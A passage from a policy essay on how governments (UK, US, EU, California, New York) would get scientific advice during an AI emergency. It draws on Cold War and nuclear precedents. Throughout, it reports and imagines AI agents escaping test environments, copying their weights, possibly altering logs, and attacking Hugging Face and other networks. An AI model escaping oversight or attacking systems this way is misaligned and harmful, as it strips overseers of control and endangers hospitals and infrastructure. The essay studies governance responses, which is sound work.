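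AISI also tends to provide only evidence. Its public report on AI trends gives decision makers data and deliberately makes no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That suits an adviser who shouldn't make the decision, but a minister who asked AISI whether to shut down a data centre would need other officials to turn its findings into options.

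Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and that access can lapse. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

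In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She divided her time between the institute and Downing Street and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). In an emergency, someone who knew the institute's tests could explain them to the prime minister in person. But she would be needed in both places at once, and the prime minister might hear her view instead of the whole team's.

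AISI's website still listed Leung in both posts in June 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister the following month and reorganised the government's work on AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out the new structure without mentioning her or the adviser's post, so her earlier appointment is poor evidence of who would brief Burnham now.

The reorganisation moved responsibility for AISI from the technology department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce there under Patrick Vallance, who reports directly to him and was chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic. Few people have more experience of advising ministers in an emergency, but Vallance's taskforce exists to spread AI through public services and promote growth, and the announcement gave it no emergency role. If he advised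 against a shutdown, critics could ask whether he was protecting his own programme.

AISI's advice can reach the prime minister quickly. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham received the institute's letter about AI outrunning human control over a weekend and read parts of it to MPs on the Monday. But AISI's scientists had time to write that letter, and they might not have that time in an emergency.

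In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control over AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered by describing AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He didn't name a lead department or a coordinating mechanism.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked for a reply within two weeks. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government would establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and that it could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial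 Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI, NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport will work out how the government would respond. The Cabinet Office issued the announcement jointly with all three. In the invented case, NCSC might treat the traffic as a cyberattack while AISI studied the model and the health department worried about 60 hospitals. The Cabinet Office looks like the natural lead because the AI minister and AISI now sit at the centre of government, but it would be better for officials to agree on the lead before an emergency.

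Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, objected that the October measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her criticism in full. The plan could still be useful, because a response team doesn't need a new law to read logs that a company hands over willingly. The lack of new powers and obligations would matter if a company refused.

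SAGE could probably be convened for AI too. The activation rules don't depend on the type of hazard, so COBR could call it, or the chief scientific adviser could call a precautionary meeting. Finding members would be harder. If most of them came from AISI, the main committee would be reviewing work by its members' colleagues and could miss a mistake shared across the institute. The secretariat could reduce that risk by inviting academics, security engineers from other industries and specialists from a rival AI company, although the last would have a conflict of interest.

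On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, but does not name the members or mention emergencies. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, so this one would receive scientific advice rather than supply it.

The committee could still help, because ministers who have discussed AI agents several times will follow a briefing more quickly than those hearing the term for the first time. Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet but was now extremely relieved that he had, because Narayan had raised everyone's understanding. The danger is that the committee's role could be confused with COBR's. If the agent escaped on a day when both could meet, it would have to be clear which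 one had the authority to order the shutdown.

### United States

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to the Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI's £66 million (about $88 million) is nearly nine times as much, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

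Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other leading companies and didn't provide for making the results public. A president could ask CAISI about a misbehaving model, but CAISI might know very little about it if the developer had no agreement.

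On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave much of the work on dangerous models to the security agencies. Officials develop classified tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

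The scheme is entirely voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Officials consult NIST's director when they design the scheme, but the order doesn't name him among those who decide which models it covers, and it doesn't mention CAISI.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. Two other limits matter more in an emergency. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside it. The access period is also tied to release, so the review gives no warning about a model that gets out while its developer is still testing it. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents that attacked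 Hugging Face in July used two OpenAI models during an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased.

The order told the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with companies to find software weaknesses, check them and decide which to repair first. If an AI system were exploiting a flaw in thousands of networks, the clearinghouse could tell a water company which patch to install that night. But it relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it.

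The government has also acted without consent. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators objected to what they called a "black-box" process. They feared that unpredictable suspensions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that the shares of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled afterwards. The suspension showed that an American government could act quickly against a model. But if outsiders and future officials can't see what evidence the government used, they can't tell whether the decision was well advised.

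On 4 October Trump named four officials to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". They report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and was previously solicitor general of Virginia. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was a senior executive at the taxi company Uber. Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office and spent many years at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.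 All four trained as lawyers, and none has worked as an AI researcher.

The force has until about the beginning of February 2027, a period of 120 days, to report. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

There is a good case for a group like this, because in an emergency the president needs agencies to act, and each of these men can already give orders to a large one. Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies whether a foreign state is involved. Ferguson's agency can demand documents from companies. Kupor can find and hire specialists quickly, or at least knows which rules slow hiring. A committee of professors could explain the logs better, but it couldn't order anyone to disconnect a server. The members' lack of a budget also matters less if they can draw on their own agencies.

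The objection to it is that none of its members can judge whether a technical claim is true. In 1976 the vaccine advisers privately thought the odds of an epidemic were modest, but officials came to treat one as nearly certain, partly because the people who passed the message on couldn't see what was wrong with it. If CAISI's staff told the force that an agent "has not copied its weights", an official without a technical background might conclude that the danger was over. A researcher would ask whether the agent had copied the instructions and login details that another model would need to continue the attack.

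Ferguson's presence on the force could also delay warnings. He is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. An engineer at one of these organizations who calls the force about a new escape may be giving evidence to the man investigating her employer, so her lawyers might reasonably ask her to wait.

Adding two or three researchers would answer the technical objection without losing the officials' authority, and nothing in the October announcement ruled this out. The researchers would need the right to speak to the president directly, because if they reported only through Clayton, they would depend on his summary. Separating the FTC's investigation from the emergency line would be harder. Ferguson could leave the room when companies described a new incident, but then he couldn't help coordinate the response.

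### European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. One of the panel's tasks is to warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. National governments can also call on the panel's experts.

Its strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning under Article 90 of the Act. It works as follows.

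1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union as a whole. It may also suspect that a model meets the legal conditions for posing a "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties.
2. The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert with a contact at the company, the facts, and the grounds for its suspicion.
3. The Commission tells the AI Board, where the member states sit, and decides whether to investigate.
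4. If it investigates, it can require the company to hand over documents. It can also evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and may appoint members of the panel to help.
5. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

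Suppose three panel members notice that a new model can find and attack weaknesses in hospital networks without help. The panel can't demand documents from the developer, but it can ask the Commission to do so, which means it doesn't have to persuade the developer to cooperate. The Commission may refuse if the request isn't necessary or proportionate. It can also choose whether to investigate after an alert, so a reluctant Commission could read one and do nothing.

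The sequence suits a danger that builds up over weeks. No step has a fixed number of hours, and a company that disputes a request can take the Commission to court. In the invented case, the agent might have finished copying itself while officials were still checking that the alert contained everything Article 90 requires. The AI Office could also telephone the company, and most companies would probably answer, knowing that it had the power to require an answer.

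Officials may get information faster through a separate duty, which requires companies that provide models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Next Web (2026) contrasted this with the United States, where members of Congress were sending letters to get information about OpenAI's agents. They had asked 23 questions and received a partial answer without the logs. It is less clear how far the European duty covers unreleased models, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack could have fallen under that exemption.

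### How soon officials learn of an incident

Advisers may start work on the first morning or two weeks later, depending on reporting deadlines. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, sets specific deadlines for signatories: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

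California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If a developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

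Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament at the end of November, would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and provide a fuller report within 72 hours. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It currently excludes government services, so the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would not have triggered the reporting duty. Ministers have promised an amendment that commits them to review this exclusion.

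| Government | Who would examine the evidence | Who can call on them | What officials can compel | Latest time for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI and NCSC, with SAGE if activated | Ministers; COBR or the chief scientific adviser for SAGE | Nothing specific to frontier AI | No deadline for AI developers; 24 hours for essential services and data centres if the bill passes |
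| United States (federal) | CAISI, NSA and other agencies | The president and agency heads | Nothing under Executive Order 14409; the FTC can demand documents in an investigation | No deadline specific to AI |
| European Union | The AI Office and its scientific panel | The Commission; the panel can start the process with an alert | Documents and access to the model, through the Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
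| California | State officials, with no standing AI panel | The governor and state agencies | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York | The new office in the financial regulator | The governor and state agencies | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

If the invented escape began at 06:10 on a Monday, the minister had to decide by 13:00 that day. If all these rules applied to the same company and data centre, the data centre's report under the British bill could arrive as late as 06:10 on Tuesday. New York's report would be due on Thursday morning if the company had recognised the incident at once. The European code would allow until Saturday, and California until Tuesday of the third week. Companies can react much faster internally. According to The Next Web, responders to an automated alert at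 OpenAI pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Definitions can delay a report longer than the deadline does, because an event that doesn't meet the definition never triggers the deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody in the invented case had been hurt by 13:00. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company lawyer could take several days to decide whether an event meets those conditions.

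It also matters who receives a report. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services reaches officials in Sacramento who have long experience with earthquakes and wildfires. They may pass it on to Washington, but the law doesn't require them to. A federal minister in another country would have no right to see it.

The July attack is a useful test of whether companies would report in time without being told to. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. During those five days, an adviser who relied on public information would have known about the attack but not whose models had carried it out. Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information. The case can't show how often companies stay silent, because undisclosed incidents don't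 become examples.

Requiring a full report within the hour would distract the engineers who are trying to stop the agent, and what they write may be wrong. If companies have to report every odd connection, officials may receive hundreds of notices a week and miss the one that matters. A telephone call would avoid much of this. The company would say what had happened, which systems were affected, whether the incident was still going on and whom to ring back, and send a written account later. The British bill's two stages roughly follow that pattern, although the first could come much sooner than 24 hours.

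Near misses need a different approach. An agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment has caused no emergency, but a record of 50 failed attempts would help advisers estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. Ministers are considering whether the bill should cover near misses. Polo warned that any new duty to report might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. In the invented case, the data centre and perhaps the hospitals would have to report, but the company that held the logs and understood the agent would not.

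In the United States, a bill described by Defense One (2026) would create a federal channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Hugging Face's leadership supports a standard method of reporting, which is some evidence that victims see a benefit in it.

### Emergency powers

A prompt report doesn't give the minister the power to act. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis, and that voluntary commitments from companies were "imperfect and fragile". Burges Salmon explains that the Centre recommended new powers as part of a wider plan modelled on Britain's approach to biological threats. Under this plan, the government would also gather information about new dangers, set rules to prevent them, and regularly test its response with the leading companies.

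In the invented case, a minister with the power to obtain information could demand the unprocessed fragments of the missing logs at noon and let AISI's specialists search them, instead of waiting for the company to recover the rest. With the power to direct the company, she could order it to isolate the agent and keep a sealed copy for investigators. The power to restrict access to the model might help if the same agent had started to misbehave for other customers too.

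Ministers already have broad powers under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which allows them to make temporary emergency regulations when existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament has to approve them within seven days of receiving them. The government didn't use these powers even for Covid-19. In an AI emergency, officials would have to draft the regulations while the agent was still running, and the company would have no chance to work out beforehand how to obey them. An AI law written in advance would let officials and companies practise.

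A more serious problem is that British law is hard to enforce overseas. Narayan acknowledged in October that much of the technology Britain depends on comes from abroad. A minister could close a data centre in Slough, or stop a foreign company from serving British customers, but she couldn't easily make engineers in San Francisco switch off a model running in Virginia. Emergency powers would work best against harm that passes through equipment in Britain. To stop other harm, she would need the company's cooperation or help from the American government.

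American legislation could apply to more of the leading companies. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could make a company switch off its model after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to The Next Web. Such an order might be the right response to an agent that was breaking into power companies, but it might also cut off thousands of hospitals and small businesses that were using the same model for ordinary work. The secretary would therefore need advice on the harm a shutdown would cause as well as the harm from the agent.

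The June suspension of Anthropic's models shows why an emergency power needs limits. A minister could still act within the hour if the law required her to publish her reasons within a few weeks, allowed a court to review the order, and ended the order on a fixed date. Other companies could learn from the published reasons what kind of behaviour had led to a suspension. The minister might have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but she could show them to a judge or parliamentary committee in private.

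### Crisis mandates and triggers

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the foreign policy institute Chatham House, calls for bodies such as AISI to have a formal role in responding to crises as well as doing research. It argues that these institutes are suited to the role because they already have agreements with the leading companies, tools for testing models, and staff who know one another across borders. It adds that the government also needs its own experts, whom people might believe, because public trust in the technology industry is low.

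The paper supports this with three earlier crises. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world, and Britain's response drew on the technical expertise of the NCSC, which already existed. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments also built on existing institutions. The response to Covid-19 went worse, partly because the World Health Organization was already weak and had no means of enforcement. Three cases chosen by the researchers can't establish a general rule, and the paper is mostly about reform after a crisis rather than advice during one. Still, it would be surprising if a team assembled during an emergency did better than one that had worked together for years.

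A formal mandate would settle some practical questions that the British arrangements leave open. It would make clear that AISI must answer at night and that other departments should send it the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend placing its staff close to the centres of political power, which Burnham's reorganisation has partly done. They acknowledge that politicians would have to deal with rival agencies and secure the institutes' funding and legitimacy.

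Giving AISI the power to issue orders could make companies less open with it. Companies may let AISI see an unfinished model because its staff help them find faults and can't punish them for what they find. If the same staff could order a company to close a service, its lawyers would probably want to know what they were looking at and why. NCSC shows how the roles could be separated, since it helps organisations under attack while separate regulators enforce the law. AISI could likewise have a duty to advise in an emergency, while ministers keep the power to give orders.

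Wilkinson and colleagues go further and propose that emergency powers start automatically when a specified trigger occurs. The government could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and contact other governments, subject to scrutiny and limits set by the courts. Automatic triggers would prevent delays caused by everyone waiting for somebody else to declare a crisis. RAND has found that there are no clear thresholds for treating loss of control as an emergency, so writing some down would be useful even if the first version was poor.

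A trigger broad enough to catch new dangers may also catch many harmless events. Suppose companies report 1,000 suspicious incidents a year, of which 5 are serious. A trigger that catches all 5, along with 3% of the others, will go off about 35 times, and about 30 of those will be false alarms. If each false alarm shut down a data centre at a cost of £10 million, the total would be about £300 million a year. If the trigger instead brought five experts into a two-hour call and required the company to preserve its logs, 30 false alarms a year would be a tolerable nuisance for the government.

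Automatic meetings and orders to preserve evidence therefore seem easier to justify than automatic restrictions. Ministers could reserve these restrictions for a few conditions that almost never occur by accident, such as an agent running without authorisation at several unrelated companies. The advisers would also need permission to meet without a trigger, because the list of triggers would not cover everything an agent might do.

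## Links to military command, intelligence and other governments

Commanders and security councils need the same help from advisers as ministers do, but it is harder to provide because much of the evidence is secret, advice passes through a chain of command, and an opponent may have caused the event. A false alarm can also do more harm, since a commander who believes it may attack another country, while a minister may close a data centre unnecessarily.

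### When the decision maker is a commander

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can help. Suppose 40 engineers in a country understand a particular AI model and six of them hold security clearances. A military commander can show classified logs only to those six, and they can't call a colleague elsewhere about an odd entry. Clearing someone new usually takes weeks or months. Officials can sometimes avoid this delay by giving an uncleared engineer a short extract without saying whose network it came from.

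Caveats can get lost as a finding moves up the chain of command. If four officers summarise a finding in turn, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat that the evidence is weak, the commander has a 41% chance of hearing it. An adviser who speaks to the commander directly, in person or by telephone, avoids most of that loss.

When an opponent may be responsible, scientists often know what happened without knowing who did it. After the Salisbury poisonings of March 2018, British government scientists at Porton Down identified the nerve agent as Novichok. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, gave the impression in an interview that the scientists were also certain it came from Russia. In April the laboratory's chief executive said that they had not established the agent's precise source, and that the government had used other evidence to blame Russia. The government's conclusion may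 have been sound, but the difference between Johnson's account and the laboratory's gave Russia an easy way to attack it.

Commanders have also mistaken equipment failures for attacks. On 3 June 1980 displays at American command posts showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers contacted the warning sites directly and learned that the radars and satellites had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip had been putting 2s in place of 0s. The check worked because it didn't depend on the broken equipment. If one AI system summarises both the radar and the satellite data, the two summaries may not be independent evidence, even if they agree.

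In a third invented case, a navy discovers at 02:00 that an AI agent is on the network that carries its radar data. The traffic comes from rented servers in a rival country. The advisers at first think it equally likely that the rival sent the agent or that it escaped from a company at home. Attackers usually hide their location, so the advisers estimate that the rival would use servers in its own country in 30% of attacks. They estimate that an escaped agent would end up there 10% of the time. The location of the servers therefore raises the odds of an attack to 3 to 1, or 75%.

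At 03:00 an engineer finds that the agent logged in with a domestic AI company's test account. The advisers would expect to see this in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, because the rival would have had to steal the account. The odds of an attack fall to 3 to 8, a probability of 27%. A commander who had struck back at 02:15 would have acted on an estimate that a single log entry later reversed.

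He could still have disconnected the network and switched to a backup radar link at 02:15, which is sensible whoever sent the agent. Advisers can sort any commander's options this way. Steps that are right under both explanations come first, and those that are right under only one are held back until there is more evidence.

### The scientists of 1945

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic weapons. Four physicists who worked on the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, formed its Scientific Panel and joined its meeting on 31 May. According to the minutes, those present generally agreed that the United States could not warn the Japanese, and Stimson accepted that the best target would be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Lawrence later recalled that they had spent about ten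 minutes over lunch discussing a harmless demonstration of the bomb. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. Seven of them, led by James Franck, finished a report on 11 June proposing a demonstration of the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. They also argued that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

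Franck took the report to Washington, where officials told him that Stimson was away. Compton added a covering note pointing out that the report didn't discuss the lives that using the bomb might save. There is no clear evidence that Stimson read the report.

On 16 June the Scientific Panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It also said it had no special competence in political and military problems. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

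Through the panel, four scientists could put their views to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, within weeks. But their answer combined a technical judgment with a political one. They knew whether a demonstration bomb was likely to explode and what observers would see, but they didn't have the intelligence needed to judge whether the Japanese government would then surrender. It would have been more useful to tell Stimson how soon they could stage a demonstration and how likely it was to fail, and to say that they could not predict how the Japanese government would respond.

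The Franck group asked the wider question but had no direct access to Stimson. Its members knew no more about Japan's intentions than the panel did, so nobody can say that their advice would have ended the war. The procedure was still poor, because their dissent reached Stimson's office with a rebuttal from Compton, who supervised the Chicago laboratory and sat on the panel that opposed a demonstration. In an AI emergency, dissenting experts should be able to send a one-page statement to the decision maker without going through the people they disagree with.

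### A science committee in the White House

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The following month President Dwight Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser, and moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its members were mostly academics who came to Washington for a couple of days a month. Killian could see the president directly and attended meetings of the National Security Council.

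This gave Eisenhower technical advice from people who didn't run the weapons programmes. In April 1958 Killian told him that the committee thought a halt to nuclear tests would benefit the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted to continue testing. According to the official memorandum of the meeting, Eisenhower said that he had never been completely convinced by Teller's side. He had little basis for challenging it before he had his own scientists.

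That summer Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 180 stations could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Their estimate was based largely on a single American underground test. More tests that autumn showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Opponents of a test ban used the correction to argue against it, and Soviet officials suspected a political motive. The scientists had independent access to the president, but the estimate they gave him still rested on very little data. The estimate would have done less damage if everyone had heard from the start that one more test might change it.

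Access also depended on the president's goodwill. Former science advisers publicly opposed Richard Nixon's missile defence system. Richard Garwin, a serving member of PSAC, testified to Congress in 1970 against the supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Garwin used public information rather than the confidential report he had helped to write, but the White House still saw his testimony as disloyal. In 1973 Nixon accepted the PSAC members' resignations, appointed nobody to replace them, and abolished the science adviser's office as part of a White House staff reduction. The office's duties went to the director of the National Science Foundation, who was to advise on civilian science. For advice on weapons, the president again depended mostly on the departments that wanted to buy them.

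Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976, which can protect the office but can't make a president listen to its advice. Garwin combined confidential advice with public criticism. These tasks probably need separate people, so that one adviser can speak to the president in confidence and stay out of public argument while others outside government remain free to criticise.

### Nuclear specialists on call

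PSAC advised on policy over months. For emergencies, the United States has the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), part of the National Nuclear Security Administration. The government set up NEST's forerunner in the mid-1970s, after a hoax extortion letter claimed there was a nuclear bomb in Boston. Most of the team's specialists have ordinary jobs at the nuclear laboratories and take turns on call.

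Suppose a police officer's radiation detector goes off beside a lorry at a port. The system works roughly like this.

1. The officer holds a second instrument against the lorry, which records how much radiation there is at each energy.
2. She sends the file to an on-call service named Triage, where scientists can answer at any hour.
3. They compare the pattern with those of known materials. It might come from a medical isotope, a load of ceramic tiles or plutonium.
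4. They telephone her with the answer and say how sure they are.
5. If the material is dangerous, a team travels to the port. Other specialists stay at the laboratories, run calculations, and brief whoever is in command.

The specialists advise the FBI or a military commander, who makes the decisions. A separate group assesses threatening letters by examining whether the design described would work, whether the writer seems likely to act, and whether he could have obtained the material.

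Much of this would suit an AI emergency. Everyone would know the telephone number beforehand, and a commander could send a log file to engineers on call and receive an initial assessment within the hour. Other specialists could assess a message from an anonymous employee who claims that a model has escaped, as NEST's colleagues assess extortion letters.

The science would be much less settled for AI than for nuclear material. Plutonium gives off the same pattern of radiation in every country and every year, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and keep logs in different formats. An AI agent might also alter its own logs. The nuclear specialists work under government contracts at the laboratories that design the weapons, but most of the equivalent AI engineers work for private companies. A government would therefore need agreements to borrow them and rules about what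 they could examine at a competitor.

Chatham House has proposed that allied countries create rapid-response teams of technical experts, based in the international network of AI institutes, to diagnose threats and help with operations. The proposal starts with allies because they already have agreements for sharing intelligence. Britain's planned capability for incidents involving AI agents could become a national version of these teams. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department created a taskforce with defence and nuclear experts to test AI models for national security risks, but testing a model before release is different from responding to an emergency at short notice. No government appears to have built a complete system for emergency technical advice yet.

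Governments could set up a small version before the science improves. Six engineers on a rota, a secure way to send files and an agreed log format would be better than searching for experts after an AI agent has escaped.

### Defence and intelligence advice on AI

Defence ministries have their own scientists. Britain's has a chief scientific adviser and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which includes Porton Down. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, oversees the office that brings AI into the armed forces and sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. People in these posts have clearances and know the commanders. But unlike PSAC's members, they have programmes to defend, because their departments are buying AI, and they may be slow to tell a general that the system he relies on is faulty.

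Intelligence agencies look mainly for hostile people and states, but they now watch AI systems too. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of possible future risks from autonomous systems that evade human oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025). A year later he announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5's headquarters, whose assessments would "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

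The centre draws on AISI, NCSC and the National Crime Agency. El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic report that relays Politico's reporting, adds that the centre will focus on emerging trends and leave decisions to the government. MI5 has similar centres for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. The new centre is partly meant to stop departments from giving ministers conflicting assessments.

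A single assessment would help a minister who has no time to compare three, but it can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose two AISI specialists tell NCSC that an agent has probably copied itself. NCSC reports this to ministers, AISI reports it separately, and MI5's centre includes it in its own assessment. Ministers would see three organisations in agreement, when all three relied on the same two people. Each organisation should therefore name the original source of the judgement in its report, at least by team.

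In October 2026 the heads of MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and GCHQ briefed the Cabinet together. The Times first reported the briefing, and the Saudi newspaper Okaz relayed its report. McCallum, the head of MI5, told ministers that AI was the most important thing they had to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when warnings had not led to enough action. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review, not a response to an imminent threat. It shows that the agencies can get the whole Cabinet's attention for AI, but not how quickly they could explain a new incident.

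In 2023, the head of GCHQ briefed Rishi Sunak's Cabinet on AI alongside the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, The Independent reported. Reports of the 2026 briefing name only the three agency heads. The earlier pairing seems better for an emergency, because a minister could ask the intelligence chief what an opponent wants and the scientific adviser how the system works.

MI6 also has contacts inside the AI industry. Its head, Blaise Metreweli, told a conference in Doha in December 2026 that "we're with the labs", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. An intelligence officer may hear about a problem before the company reports it. She then has to protect her source, which can make it hard to show the evidence to the scientists who could check it.

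### The line between Washington and Beijing

If an escaped American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government. The Cold War offers a precedent for dealing with this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They already had a direct line, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

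The United States and China began more slowly, agreeing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They discussed AI during trade consultations in September. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

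Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for either side to promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, public statements still didn't reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

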